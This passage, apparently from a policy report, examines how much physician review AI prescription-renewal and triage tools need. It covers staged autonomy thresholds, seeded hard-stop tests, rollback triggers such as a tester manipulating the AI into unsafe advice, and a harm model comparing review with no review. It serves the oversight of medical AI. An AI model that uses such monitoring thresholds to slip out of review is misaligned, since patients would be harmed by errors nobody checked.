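| Doctronic | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per drug group | Next 1,000 patients | No pass mark in the original agreement |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Agreement above 98%, then above 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | Agreement of at least 95%, and no missed hard stops |

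Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both of the other companies' tests, while its 97% rate would pass Nolla's. A contract therefore has to define agreement, preferably as a match between the AI's decision and the one the first physician made before seeing it. Even then, a high rate may only mean that reviewers approve everything.

A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that requires the AI to refuse or hand the case to a person. Counting missed hard stops is a better safety measure, but very few patients may have one. If 5% do, the 100 patients in Nolla's first stage would include about five, and an AI that misses 45% of hard stops would still have a 5% chance of catching all five. Adding invented patients with hard stops would fix this. If the AI misses none of 300 test cases with hard stops, its true miss rate on cases like those is probably below 1%.

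### Three stages for the hypothetical plan

Each function should move through the stages separately.

| Stage | What physicians read | Who approves the move to this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Every case | Every output before release, except emergency advice, which goes out at once | The medical director, at launch |
| Selected cases | Cases that a rule, the AI or the member refers, before release; a sample of the rest afterwards | The medical director |
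| Samples | A monthly sample afterwards, plus any case that the AI or the member refers | The medical director and the plan's governing body |

The same test can apply to both moves. Physicians from outside the vendor judge the AI's original drafts for 3,000 recent cases that would be released unread at the next stage. The function advances if they find no more than two dangerous errors, which suggests a true rate below about 0.2%. The reviewers must also have passed their latest seeded-error test, and the AI must have caught all 300 test cases with hard stops.

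For the hypothetical plan's triage function, the first move would release conversations with no listed danger symptom. Every 90,000 such conversations contain 40 undertriaged emergencies, so 3,000 would contain about 1.3 on average, and the function would pass about 85% of the time. Collecting 3,000 conversations would take less than two weeks, and reading them would cost about $40,000.

The second move would release the danger-symptom cases. At the current error rate, 3,000 of these cases would include about 69 undertriaged emergencies, so the function would fail by a wide margin. Triage therefore stays at the second stage until the AI improves substantially, no matter how many months pass without a complaint.

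The vendor can ask for a move but can't make one. A date or a number of completed cases should never trigger it automatically.

### What brings review back

Utah requires companies in its newer treatment pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The event also pauses the AI's independent work and returns the product to 100% physician review. This suits acne cream, where severe harm should be very rare. But if every missed emergency in triage counted as a severe event, the hypothetical plan would never leave full review, because it still misses 72 a year, more than one a week. Its triggers need to distinguish new or growing problems from the known error rate.

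| What happens | What the plan does |
|---|---|
| A member dies or suffers lasting injury after wrong advice | Physicians read every case in that function from the same day, until the vendor fixes the cause and passes a retest |
| An audit of 1,000 danger-symptom cases finds 34 or more undertriaged emergencies, against about 23 expected | The function goes back one stage, and the plan doubles the audit |
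| The vendor changes a safety threshold, or an update changes more than 5% of urgency ratings in the silent run | The function goes back one stage, and the count of 3,000 starts again |
| Reviewers fail a seeded-error test | A second physician reads every urgency case, as the contract requires |
| A tester manipulates the AI into unsafe advice, or the AI makes an error that reviewers can't see in the transcript | The plan switches the function off |

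The third trigger would apply to a change Doctronic is considering. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals, because so many referrals were overcautious. That may well be sensible, but the first five months of results would then come from a system that patients no longer use.

Full review can't catch errors that leave no trace in the transcript, so the last trigger stops the function instead. When the plan switches a function off, it needs somewhere to send members, such as a nurse line.

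Returning to full review also requires more staff time. Reading all of the hypothetical plan's conversations takes about 128 physician hours a week, compared with 38 for the escalated ones. If the vendor can't supply the extra hours within a day, the plan has to switch the function off.

### The argument from access

Advocates of more autonomy object that such schemes compare AI with a doctor many patients can't see. Zikry writes that cost and doctor shortages leave Americans "choosing between AI and nothing". His employer, Counsel Health, sells AI care, but the shortage is real. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. An Intermountain Health executive expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

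The memorandum adds that ordinary renewals are often less careful than critics assume. A covering doctor may approve them from a queue with little attention to recent lab results, and pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records. But the office concedes that missing information does the most damage in long-term illness, which Doctronic's drugs treat.

Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, cites 125,000 preventable US deaths a year from people not taking their medicine, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the medicine. His company profits from making medicine easier to get, and neither number measures how many deaths faster renewals would prevent.

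The argument is weaker for a health plan than for the general public, since members have insurance and often a nurse line. Some still can't get an appointment for weeks. The plan can find out how many by using the assistant to survey a sample of members about what they would have done without it.

Physicians' organizations are more cautious, and they have their own professional interest. The American College of Physicians told Utah's medical board that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening illness. It said it is concerned by any proposal to let AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, told the Los Angeles Times that AI practicing alone should meet very high standards and that he doesn't think it can.

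The American Medical Association's November 2026 policy against licensing AI as a physician is compatible with lighter review. In Utah, each AI prescription still carries the name of a licensed clinician, who remains responsible even if nobody read it first. The policy does conflict with proposals to license AI itself as a practitioner.

That idea came up at a November 2025 workshop held by the Peterson Health Technology Institute, or PHTI, which published its report in February 2026. The participants came from health systems, health plans, technology developers, investment firms and federal agencies, so some stood to gain from wider use. On evidence, they wanted four things:

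- a comparison with the care that local patients actually get, since only about half receive what guidelines recommend
- stronger evidence for riskier uses
- benchmarks based on patients' health, such as time to controlled blood pressure
- minimum safety standards that tighten if adverse events increase

They called for rules on delegating prescribing to AI, standards for documenting its decisions, payment for work that AI does alone, and clearer liability. They disagreed about whether to start with low-risk patients or those who have the most to gain. The report suggests letting AI earn independence gradually, as medical residents do.

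A plan should be wary of a workshop proposal to let companies update the underlying model without a full new submission once they have validated their method for adjusting doses. A new model can apply the same method differently, so the plan would still need to do its own retest.

The federal government is taking on a much harder case. In January 2026, its health research agency, ARPA-H, announced ADVOCATE, a program to develop the first FDA-authorized AI agent that provides specialty care for cardiovascular disease around the clock. Zikry describes the aim as AI that manages heart failure independently. He writes that only 1% of heart failure patients receive the recommended drugs and that more than half die within five years. The potential benefit is large, but a wrong dose could kill. A development program isn't evidence that the AI works, so a vendor can't cite it as a reason to relax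 review.

### When review does more harm than good

The advocates are right that review delays care, leads some members to give up while they wait, and uses physicians' time. If the hypothetical plan's assistant drafts 20,000 prescription renewals a year and each takes four minutes to review, the reviews take 1,333 hours and cost about $267,000. In that time, the same physicians could have seen about 5,300 patients for 15 minutes each.

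The table compares serious harm with and without review before release. It assumes that reviewers catch 60% of dangerous errors but wrongly refuse 200 renewals. It also assumes that serious harm follows 10% of dangerous errors that get through, 1% of wrong refusals, and 1% of cases where a member misses doses while waiting. With a slow queue, 600 members miss doses; with a fast one, 150 do.

| Members seriously harmed per year | Slow queue | Fast queue | Fast queue, better AI |
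|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors in the AI's drafts | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| **Harmed without review** | **10** | **10** | **5** |
| Harmed by errors that reviewers miss | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Harmed by wrong refusals | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmed by waiting | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Harmed with review** | **12** | **7.5** | **5.5** |

With a slow queue, review harms two more people than it saves, even though it catches most of the dangerous errors. Speeding up the queue is the first remedy, and it makes review worthwhile again. In the last column, the AI has improved so much that even fast review does slightly more harm than good. All three versions would fail the test of two dangerous errors in 3,000, so an error limit alone could keep review in place after it has stopped helping.

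The plan needs two comparisons to find out which column it is in. The first concerns accuracy and requires no experiment, because the software already keeps both the AI's draft and the physician's version. Outside physicians read the cases where the two differ and choose the better version without knowing which is which. Their choices show how many drafts the reviewer improved and how many the reviewer made worse.

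The second comparison tests the effect of delay. The plan randomly assigns low-risk requests either to approval before release or to immediate release, followed by a physician reading the case within a day. It follows everyone who made a request, including those who gave up, because counting only completed renewals would miss people harmed by the wait.

A trial of this size can't measure serious harm directly. Distinguishing a rate of 10 cases in 20,000 from a rate of 12 in 20,000 would take more than 800,000 members in each group. But about 570 in each group are enough to tell whether 3% of members miss doses or only 0.75%. The plan can then estimate the harm from published evidence on what happens when people stop taking each drug. That estimate will be rough, so a difference as small as the one in the last column shouldn't decide the question on its own.

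The law may also prevent the plan from acting on the result. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. A plan in a state without such a waiver should focus on making the queue faster. Where the law allows a change and the comparisons clearly favor it, the plan can review a sample of renewals afterwards and move most of the 1,333 hours to the danger-symptom queue.
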